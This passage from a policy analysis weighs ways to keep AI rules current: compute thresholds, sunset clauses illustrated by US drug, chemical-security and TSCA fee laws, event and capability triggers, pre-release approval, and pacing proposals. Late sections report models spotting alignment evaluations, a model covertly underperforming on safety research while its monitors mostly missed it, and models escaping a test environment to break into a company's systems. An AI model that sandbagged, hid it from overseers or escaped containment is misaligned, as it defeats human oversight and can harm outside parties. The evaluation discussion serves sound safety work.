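If providers notify the Commission of 80 models in 2027 and it accepts rebuttals for 30 of them, the threshold is too low, since more than a third of the models above it do not belong in the category. If the Commission instead accepts two rebuttals but has to designate 20 models below the threshold, the threshold is too high or training compute is the wrong measure. Few rebuttals and few designations would be evidence that the threshold is well set only if the Commission had looked for dangerous models below it. Because providers of those models do not have to report serious incidents, the Commission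 would need to use complaints, whistleblowers and its own tests.

The Commission could publish a decision every year on whether to change the threshold, with its reasons. If it found in March 2027 that the threshold was wrong and a better one was in force by the end of that year, delegated updating would have worked quickly enough to be useful. A reasoned decision to keep the threshold at 10^25 would also be evidence that delegated updating works, provided that later rebuttals, designations and incidents supported the decision. If the Commission repeatedly found the threshold wrong but adopted no delegated act to change it, that would suggest that the legislature should set a schedule of changes in the law itself.

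Under the Act's one relevant deadline, the Commission must report on its delegated powers at least nine months before their first five-year term ends, or by about the start of November 2028. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right and the threshold is still 10^25, about 160 models will have passed it by then.

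## Whether sunset clauses bring renewal or lapse

The European Commission could leave the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP for more than two years because it stays in force unless someone changes it. With a sunset clause, the threshold would expire on a set date unless the Parliament and the Council voted to keep it.

A sunset clause changes who benefits from deadlock. To repeal an ordinary US law, its opponents need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters need the same support to renew it. A minority that could never have repealed the law can then end it by blocking renewal.

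### Why some scholars want laws to expire

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, bases her case for sunset clauses on the history of US financial regulation. She argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress passes major financial laws only after a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and so picks ready-made solutions that often suit the problem badly. The flaws show as markets change, but the American system of checks and balances makes the laws very hard to amend. Romano and Levin (2021) likewise contrast static laws with markets that keep innovating in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*. Romano proposes giving major financial laws and the regulations under them an expiry date and an automatic review, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018).

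Legislators could easily write an AI law in the same conditions, soon after a serious incident and before anyone has established its cause. But Romano's remedy works only if legislatures reliably renew the laws worth keeping, and the checks that make bad laws hard to amend also make renewal difficult.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás is more concerned with new products than with crises. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, Ranchordás (2015) argues that regulators who cannot predict how an innovation will develop should consider temporary rules, which they can test and review systematically. She argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, and so to give enough certainty in the long run, though companies may object that they need to know what the law will be.

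Critics of sunset clauses mainly complain that lobbyists get a new chance to weaken the law at every renewal, that companies hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that may lapse, and that a law can expire by accident even though most legislators support it. The United States has tried temporary laws on medicines and chemicals, with very different results.

### Drug companies and the fees they want to pay

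In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on reviewers. The power was set to expire after five years. Companies supported it because slow reviews were costing them sales, and Congress has renewed it six times.

Before each renewal, the FDA holds public meetings and negotiates a "commitment letter" with the industry, according to the think tank American Action Forum. The letter sets out how quickly the agency will work and what else it will do with the fees. Congress then passes a law to continue them.

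| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Fees begin; the FDA aims to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months by 1997 |
| 1997 | Target for standard applications falls to 10 months; new targets for meetings with companies during drug development |
| 2002 | Fees can pay for monitoring a new drug's risks for two to three years after approval |
| 2007 | That time limit ends; more money for drug safety |
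| 2012 | More contact between companies and reviewers on novel drugs, with about two more months for each review |
| 2017 | An annual fee on approved drugs replaces separate fees for factories and for changes to existing drugs |
| 2022 | More staff for cell and gene therapies; a pilot programme on measuring benefits in rare diseases |

The 2007 renewal is the best evidence that a sunset can improve a rule. Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and critics complained that the fees paid for fast approvals but too little monitoring afterwards. The 2007 law paid for more monitoring and gave the FDA the power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. Congress could have done this without a sunset, but the approaching expiry meant it had to pass a bill.

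The next renewal is well advanced. The current power expires in September 2027, and the FDA held its first public meeting on the renewal in July 2025, more than 26 months earlier (FDA, *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA and industry needed 127 negotiating sessions to agree on a letter (Orelli, *BIO 2026*, 2026). The published draft is dated 14 August 2026, and comments are due by 16 October (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). It covers the five years from October 2027 and would let the FDA extend a review deadline once at its discretion.

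Congress still has to pass the renewal. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) warns that recent renewals have all taken unexpected turns, and that the White House or Congress may use the must-pass bill as a bargaining chip. In 2022 President Biden signed the renewal on the last possible day, after legislators dropped most of the disputed reforms.

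The complaint about lobbying is partly justified here. The FDA has to consult patient and consumer groups, but it negotiates the letter only with companies. Companies have used that position partly to get faster reviews, which patients may also want, but not to end the programme.

### Chemical plants that no longer have to report

From 2007 the US government required plants holding dangerous chemicals to protect those chemicals from terrorists. Plants had to report what they held, and those at high risk had to carry out an approved security plan. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme. Congress extended the programme four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

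In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme for another two years. Senator Rand Paul objected that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated the work of other agencies, and a motion to consider the House bill failed in the Senate on 26 July. The senators left for their summer recess, and by 28 July the programme had lapsed (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023).

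CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* says the agency could no longer inspect plants, require them to report their chemicals, or make them carry out their security plans. Its roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme, and Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* adds that the inspectors could not even process reports that plants sent in. Plants could also no longer check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which no private company can do on its own.

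More than three years later, the programme has not returned. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that in May CISA was still exploring whether it could offer watchlist checks under another law. CISA's chemical-sector staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and GAO found that the agency had also cut back on voluntary site assessments. The lapse probably contributed to both reductions, but CISA was also losing staff in other areas in 2025.

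Paul's complaint about duplication had some basis. In 2021 GAO compared the programme with eight others and found some overlap with six of them, and possible gaps where the law exempted certain plants. Congress could have used a renewal to remove the overlaps and close the gaps. Instead the whole programme ended, including the parts that nobody else provided. A CISA official told Industrial Cyber (*CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*) that plants had been able to plan their security budgets years ahead, and that the sudden lapse had caused confusion.

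### The EPA's ten-year fee power

Congress has so far neither properly renewed the EPA's power to charge for chemical reviews nor let it lapse. It granted the power in June 2016, when it also required the agency to review every new chemical for unreasonable risk, and the power was due to end on 30 September 2026. The fees were supposed to cover up to a quarter of certain costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) shows that they raised much less. In 2018 the EPA expected $20 million a year, but from 2019 to 2024 it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in every year except 2021, when a round of reviews of existing chemicals brought in $28.6 million.

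The expiry date did make Congress look at the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* counts five hearings on problems with chemical reviews and how to fix them. A House draft from January 2026 would have renewed the fees for ten years and required the EPA to account for how it spent them. A Senate draft from February would have extended them to 2036.

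The approaching expiration of the EPA's fee authority under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) also attracted lobbyists. A year before the deadline, more than 100 industry groups asked Congress for faster reviews and different scientific standards along with the renewal, according to Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* (2025). Keeping the fees in some form had broad support, but there was much less agreement on the other changes.

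With elections approaching, Congress put off the reforms. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that President Trump signed a stopgap funding bill on 2 September that extended the fees only to 11 December 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that Congress still had no funding agreement on 30 November and considers another stopgap the most likely outcome. After about eight years of experience with the fees, five hearings and two drafts, Congress has extended the fees by ten weeks and may extend them by another few months.

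### What separates renewal from lapse

Industry support does not guarantee renewal. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports that chemical trade associations urged senators to save the security programme. It still expired, and about 3,300 high-risk plants dropped out of regulation.

A more important difference is what companies can do after the law expires. The duty to get approval for a new drug is permanent, and only the money for reviewing applications expires. User fees make up about half of the FDA's budget, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. If the fees stopped, companies would still need approval but would wait longer for it. At the chemical plants, by contrast, the duty itself expired. The plants lost a useful service but could keep producing and save money by doing less.

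The EPA's fees are closer to the FDA's, since companies will still need the agency to review new chemicals. But in most years the fees cover so little of the cost that losing them would slow reviews much less than at the FDA.

The expiry date may also affect whether a law is renewed. Both fee powers expire at the end of the US fiscal year, when Congress has to pass a funding bill to keep the government open and can use it to renew other expiring laws. The security programme expired two months earlier in the fiscal year. Since only one of these three laws has lapsed, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to timing and how much to what companies stood to lose.

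Legislators who rely on funding bills renew dozens of unrelated laws at once without examining any of them. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, the September stopgap also extended flood insurance, grain inspection and passport fees. Another law it extended protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks with the government. That law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and it lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. Congress has since extended it for short periods, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports that it now also expires on 11 December.

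### A three-year sunset on incident reports

Suppose the law on AI incident reports from the earlier example, which passes in January 2027 and applies from January 2028, also has a three-year sunset. If the three years run from the day the law passes, the duty applies for only two of them. Preparing a renewal as thoroughly as the FDA does would mean starting in October 2027, before any developer had filed a report. Legislators who want evidence from the duty should count from the day it applies, so that it expires in January 2031. They could then review two full years of reports in early 2030 and still have most of a year to pass a renewal.

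Three years is still a long time in AI, so the regulator would also need a way to update the threshold between renewals.

Few of the companies filing reports would have much reason to want the duty renewed. The reports would mainly help the regulator, companies that build on the models, and the public. A developer would have to do the work and might get bad publicity, and it could release its next model whether or not the duty continued. In this respect the duty resembles the chemical security programme more than the drug fees. Large developers might not fight a renewal, since they already report incidents under state laws, but the chemical security programme lapsed even though industry did little to oppose its renewal.

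The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a 2026 US House draft in which most major provisions would expire after three years, including transparency duties for developers, a federal centre for AI standards, and a block on state AI laws. Developers that prefer one national rule to many state ones would have a strong reason to seek renewal, because the blocked state laws could apply again if the federal law expired.

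But the same combination would give other groups a reason to let the transparency duties lapse. Union leaders called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry because it blocks state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In three years, the argument would probably be about the power of the states, with little attention to whether the duties had worked. Legislators could avoid this by making the duties permanent and letting only the block on state laws expire. Developers who wanted the block renewed would then have to return to Congress, which could ask for better reporting in exchange.

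Utah has already renewed an AI law with a sunset clause, its 2024 law on telling customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The law was due to expire in May 2025, a year after it took effect. In March 2025 the state extended it to July 2027 and used the occasion to narrow the duty, so that licensed professionals had to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions. After less than a year, the state had little evidence of how the original version had worked.

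### Reviews that leave the law in force

A legislature can also require a review without letting the law expire. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices or the high-risk uses in Annex III. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the Commission finds a problem, it can propose an amendment, but the Act stays as it is until the Parliament and the Council agree.

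Requiring a review instead of setting an expiry date avoids the kind of accidental lapse that ended the chemical security programme. Even if legislators are deadlocked, an applicant rejected by a hiring tool keeps the Act's protection. But those who ignore the review lose nothing by doing so.

The 2026 amendment also left less evidence for the first full evaluation. By August 2029, the duties for hiring software will have applied for twenty months instead of the three years originally planned, and the duties for AI in regulated products for only twelve months. Evaluators will mostly examine newly designed tools, since older ones are exempt.

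Annual reviews also do not ensure that the Commission notices a problem first. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The Parliament and the Council added it during negotiations, when public anger about such images was high. The bill was already moving through the legislature, which gave them the opportunity, much as the drug fee renewal did in 2007.

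Reviews and sunset clauses work better together. In a publication on emergency laws, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, says reviews are central to whether sunset clauses work. Without a review, legislators reach the deadline with nothing new to base their decision on.

### Telling better rules from repeated votes

The number of renewals is a poor measure of a sunset clause's success. Congress extended the chemical security programme four times, yet in 2023 it still had not dealt with the overlaps that GAO had reported two years earlier. For an AI incident law, researchers could compare the text before and after each renewal and trace every change to its source. If the regulator found in 2030 that 40% of serious incidents involved models below the threshold, and the renewed law covered those models, the sunset clause would have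 worked. A renewal that left the threshold the same, or changed it only where developers had asked, would not count as success.

Researchers would also need to know what would have happened without an expiry date. They could compare the federal law with permanent state laws on the same subject, such as California's. If California corrected the same faults just as quickly, the sunset clause did little except add a risk of lapse.

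Even a well-informed change may not improve a rule, so regulators should test some changes before renewal. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, draws on field-experiment methods to make temporary rules more transparent and objective. There are too few frontier developers to compare randomly chosen groups of them, but a regulator could randomise which incident reports must include detailed technical logs. It might ask for logs in half of 200 incidents, then count how often investigators found the cause. If they succeeded in 60 of the 100 cases with logs and 35 of the 100 without, legislators would have good reason to require logs in the renewed law. If the numbers were about the same, legislators could spare developers the work.

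## Whether events should replace dates

Unlike a sunset clause, which fixes the date a duty ends, an event-based trigger leaves open the date a duty starts. In principle, the duty starts as soon as companies can comply with it or the danger appears. But someone has to declare that the event has happened, and it matters a great deal whether that person or company loses anything by waiting.

### The trigger proposed for high-risk AI

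The standards for high-risk AI were running late in November 2025, and the European Commission's proposal would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on them. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and twelve months after for AI in regulated products. The proposal also set a latest date on which the duties would start even if the Commission had made no decision.

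| Date of the Commission's decision | Duties start for listed uses | Duties start for regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

The proposal left a lot to the Commission's judgement because it did not define "adequate", and the supporting measures could be harmonised standards, technical specifications adopted by the Commission itself, or guidelines. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the duties with guidelines alone. The decision also did not depend on whether member states had appointed their supervisors, although the Commission gave late appointments as a reason for the delay, so the duties could have started in countries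 where nobody was ready to enforce them.

Businesses disagreed about the idea. According to the European Parliament's research service, SME United, which represents small companies, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA, the lobby group for large technology companies, preferred fixed dates. Small companies may have cared more about standards because they have fewer lawyers to work out what the Act requires when there are no standards to follow.

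The Council chose fixed dates on 13 March 2026, and two committees of the Parliament did the same five days later (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). In the explanatory statement of their report, they give legal certainty and predictability as the reason. The Parliament and the Council were both concerned about the uncertainty over when the rules would take effect, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

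The dates they chose were the Commission's own backstops, so their change removed the chance of the duties starting earlier. The loss will probably be small, because the standards bodies had published only one standard by early December 2026. A decision that month would have brought the hiring duties forward by six months. Each further month without enough standards reduces that gain by a month, leaving none from June 2027.

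In return, providers of hiring software learned their deadline more than sixteen months ahead instead of six. Roccia (2026) points out in *A view from Brussels* that fixed dates also give the people writing the standards a firm target, though opinions vary on whether this helps. A trigger without a backstop could have let some of the companies facing the duties postpone them, because employees of AI companies sit on the committees that write the standards and could have worked slowly.

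The fixed dates carry their own risk, because the standards may be late again. If they are, legislators will have to let the duties take effect without them or pass another amendment. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the recitals that the Commission should have supporting measures in place in due time, but they attached no consequence if it does not.

### A medicines law that waited for its database

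The EU had already tied the start of a law to an event without setting a latest date. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) created a common procedure for approving clinical trials of medicines, with applications made through an online portal. It was to apply six months after the Commission published a notice that the portal and its database worked, and no earlier than 28 May 2016. The European Parliament and Council left the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to draw up the specifications and time frame for both with the member states and the Commission.

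The EU Clinical Trial Regulation entered into force on 16 June 2014. The EMA endorsed a time frame for the portal in December 2015, according to *News from the clinical trial portal and database*. In June 2017, the agency postponed the regulation's application from October 2018 to 2019 because of technical difficulties with the IT systems, Brennan (2017) reported in *Application of EU Clinical Trial Regulation Delayed to 2019*. In July 2020, the regulation looked unlikely to apply before 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Despite further predicted delays, Commission publishes further clarifications*.

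The EMA's management board confirmed on 21 April 2021 that the system worked, according to the European Commission's *Clinical trials* page. The European Commission (2021) adopted its own decision on 13 July and published the notice on 31 July. The notice started the final six months before the regulation applied, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Six-month countdown to go-live for the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)* (2021). The regulation applied from 31 January 2022, more than seven and a half years after it entered into force and five years and eight months after the earliest date it allowed.

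Ordinary software problems caused the delay, but the law made it easy for them to continue. The EMA could postpone the start of the regulation without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. To postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, the Commission had to propose an amendment, defend it in public and get it adopted before 2 August 2026. A fixed date can still be postponed, but someone has to ask openly. The American law on tracing medicines had fixed dates that also slipped, though by two years or less for everyone except small pharmacies. Two laws are too few to show that fixed dates shorten delays, especially since the two systems differed in difficulty.

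A backstop alone would not have been enough for the clinical trials regulation. If the regulation had applied in 2018 without a working portal, researchers would have had no way to submit applications under the new procedure. The legislators would also have needed a fallback, such as applications by email to national authorities. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't have this problem, because a provider can comply without a harmonised standard.

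The wait was also less dangerous than a similar wait for AI would be, because the older EU directive on clinical trials stayed in force until January 2022 and continued to protect patients in trials. A job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects in 2027 can rely on general laws on discrimination and data protection, but not on an earlier version of the AI Act's requirements, because none exists.

### Rules that start when AI can do the compliance work

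O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose a trigger based on cost. They disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think AI will make many regulatory duties cheaper to meet. AI agents could run safety tests on other models, watch for incidents and draft the reports that regulators require. A rule that would burden a small developer today might cost it very little in three years.

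A legislature may impose a rule before AI tools make compliance cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Such a trigger would limit the cost for every company the rule covers, whereas a compute threshold protects small companies by exempting them.

Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The law would cover models trained with more than $10 million of computing power that either made a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halved the cost of doing so. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated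 tool could identify the models the law covered. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law and miss no more than 1% of those inside it. It would also have to be available to all affected companies on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.

If developers submitted 1,000 models and ten were dangerous, a tool that only just met the standard would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about ten of the 990 harmless ones. About half of the flagged models would be harmless. That is tolerable if people review each flagged model, which the required readable summary would help them do. Testing all 1,000 would cost at most $10 million.

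The 1% limit on missed models is much harder to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would have to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. There may never be 300 separate such models, and if there were, the law would already be far too late. The Secretary could accept tests on altered versions of a few models, but the tool might do worse on a new model.

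The main objection, which O'Keefe and Frazier recognise, is that the dangerous ability may arrive before the tool that makes compliance cheap. Suppose a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen appears in March 2028, and a suitable tool appears that December. The export ban would start in January 2029. For about ten months the developer could lawfully send the weights abroad, and nobody could get them back.

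This makes the idea better suited to duties such as filing transparency reports, where starting a year late does limited and mostly reversible harm. It would also need a latest start date, since the example has none and could stall as the clinical trials regulation did. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to encourage companies to build compliance tools, because they could expect customers once the law took effect. That incentive would apply to an independent software company but not to a frontier developer that would rather avoid the law, and the tool might need to run on that developer's model.

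Some compliance burdens will also remain however capable AI becomes. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation will not shorten that wait.

### Duties that start at a measured ability

A capability trigger imposes a duty on a developer when its model shows a particular ability in a test. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its security once its model can carry out a cyberattack that would take a skilled person a week. Because this kind of trigger measures ability directly, it should track danger better than one based on training compute.

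O'Keefe and Frazier's example law already contains such a test, but it is hard to apply. Suppose 10% of untrained people with internet access succeed at a harmless laboratory task that stands in for making a pathogen. A model that raised their success rate to 15% would meet the 50% condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, evaluators would need two groups of nearly 700 people, one with the model and one without. Few organisations could run a trial that large for every new model, so evaluators would have to rely on smaller studies or on biology quizzes, which measure the danger less directly.

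The choice of evaluator also matters. The developer knows the model best and can test it earliest, but it has a reason to want a low score, because a high one would bring it new duties. An outside evaluator has less reason to want a low score, unless the developer pays it and can hire someone else next time. A government evaluator avoids that conflict but may lack the staff. The AI Office can now demand access to models, but with 36 people it would struggle to repeat every developer's tests.

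Even an honest evaluator may discover an ability late. Testing, confirming the result and giving the developer notice all take time, and the next model keeps improving meanwhile. If the ability is dangerous at level D and doubles every d months, and L months can pass between one test and the start of the duty, the legislature should set the trigger at

D / 2^(L/d)

Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If evaluators test every three months, need a month to confirm a result and give two months' notice, the total delay L is six months. The trigger should then be about 14 hours, so that the duty starts by the time models reach 40. With a trigger of 40 hours, models might be handling tasks of more than 110 hours when the duty starts. But a lower trigger covers more models that are not yet dangerous.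 Measurement is also a problem, since in May 2026 METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

A legislature can deal with some of this uncertainty by starting the duty when evaluators can no longer rule out the ability, instead of waiting for proof. Anthropic did this under its own safety framework in May 2025. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the relevant threshold for help with weapons. But a developer that sets such a rule for itself can also relax it, and a law would need someone else to judge what counts as ruling an ability out.

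Models that recognise tests present a different problem, which more testing of the same kind does not solve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the model would act the same way when it believed nobody was checking, although its suspicion doesn't prove that it changed its behaviour.

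There is better evidence that a model can score below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. The model did not disclose the drop, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, not with a wish to avoid regulation. But a duty triggered by a score of 15% would have taken effect only when the work was described as capabilities research.

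A capability trigger is safer as an addition to other triggers than as a replacement. A duty could start when a model's measured ability reaches a set level, when the model causes a serious incident, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. If a model hid its ability, the duty would still start by the fixed date.

### Making the product wait for the rule

All these designs let companies sell a product before the rule takes effect. Medicines law, by contrast, requires approval before a new drug can be sold. REACH's registration duty, known as "no data, no market", is a weaker version of this requirement.

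When a company can't release a product until a regulator has reviewed it, the company has a financial reason to want a fast review. The people who controlled the clinical trials portal had no such incentive, because they lost no sales while it was late. A drug company loses sales every month that the FDA spends on its application, which is why the industry has paid for more reviewers since 1992. If frontier developers could not release a model until the AI Office had examined it, they would probably lobby for a larger AI Office.

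The weaker version, which requires companies to submit documents before sale, does little for safety if nobody has time to read them. The many inadequate REACH dossiers illustrate this risk.

Full approval avoids that weakness but can keep good products off the market, as Americans' long wait for new sunscreen ingredients suggests. The FDA aims to review a standard drug application in ten months. If reviewing an AI model took as long, a developer that releases a model every four months would have two newer ones ready before the review ended. If the newer models were also safer, the delay would leave people using less safe ones.

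Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced AI model is released. This requirement would not cover everything a developer does before release. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had escaped from a test environment, and a developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor.

### Proposals to slow frontier development

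Several proposals from 2026 are meant to slow AI development itself so that tests and rules can catch up. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

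In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei detailed a plan that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Unlike approval before sale, this wait would apply to models the developer uses only internally.

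A wait of that length could slow the growth of AI capability considerably if it applied to every generation of models. If abilities double every four months because developers take that long to build a model twice as capable, adding 60 to 90 days to each cycle would stretch the doubling time to six or seven months. Over the forty months between the AI Act's entry into force and its duties on hiring software, abilities would then grow about 50- to 100-fold instead of 1,024-fold.

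The effect would probably be smaller in practice. During the wait, developers could improve the current model, buy more chips or use older models to prepare the next training run. The rule would cover only a "much stronger" model, so a company might release several slightly stronger ones instead. Someone would have to measure how much stronger each model is, which raises the same problems as capability triggers. If only American companies waited, foreign competitors could also catch up. The letter's call for an international effort is partly a response to that risk.

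A wait of sixty to ninety days is long enough for evaluators to run many existing tests, but too short for governments to change most rules. Even the shortest realistic route to a new compute threshold in the EU takes about five months. The wait would therefore help most if evaluators already had the power to extend it when they found something dangerous.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. If the limits are among them, capabilities could grow more than twentyfold before the government could slow that growth.

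David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies have shaped regulation to serve themselves. There is some reason to worry, since the largest developers can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. O'Keefe and Frazier make a similar point about compliance costs in general. The charge applies less well to the wait before using the strongest models, which would mostly hold back the companies that have them and could give competitors time to catch up. More than a thousand employees, who do not necessarily share their employers' interests, also supported the call for pacing. Sacks would have a stronger case if a final law made every new developer meet the same fixed costs than if it exempted companies far behind the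 frontier.

### Records that would decide between them

Researchers will soon be able to compare the AI Act's fixed dates directly with the trigger they replaced. They can note when the standards and guidelines for high-risk AI become good enough to use, then work out when the Commission's trigger would have started the duties. If the standards and guidelines reach that point in March 2027, the fixed date will have delayed protection for job applicants by about three months, but if they reach it after early June, the fixed date will have caused no delay.

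That would not reveal whether the fixed date made the standards bodies work faster. To find out, researchers could collect EU laws whose duties depended on unfinished standards or databases, and compare the delays under fixed dates, event triggers with a backstop date, and event triggers without one. They should also count unofficial delays, such as periods when regulators chose not to enforce the law. If laws without a backstop date ran much later even when the technical work was similar, legislators should always include one.

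The AI Office could try out capability triggers before giving them legal force. For two years it could publish the date each model would have reached the trigger, then retest the same models with better methods. If retesting found the relevant capability in 20 models, but the original tests at release had found it in only 12 of them, the trigger would have missed 40% of the models it was meant to catch. The office could also disguise some tests as ordinary work. If models scored about the same on both versions, their ability to detect tests would matter less for setting triggers.

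For automated compliance, a regulator could have an AI tool and human experts assess the same models, without telling either which ones evaluators had already found dangerous. The test should include models that the tool's makers have never seen. The results would show whether the tool is accurate enough. Comparing the date the tool first passed with the date of the first dangerous model would show whether the trigger would have come in time.

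If developers adopt a 90-day wait, evaluators should log each serious problem and when they find it, then compare the log with incidents after the wait. If they find 36 of 40 problems in the first month and only one emerges after the wait, a shorter wait would do almost as well. But 15 of the 40 might emerge only after the wait. If evaluators could have found them with a few more weeks of the same tests, 90 days is too short. If the same tests would never have found them, evaluators need better tests more than extra time.
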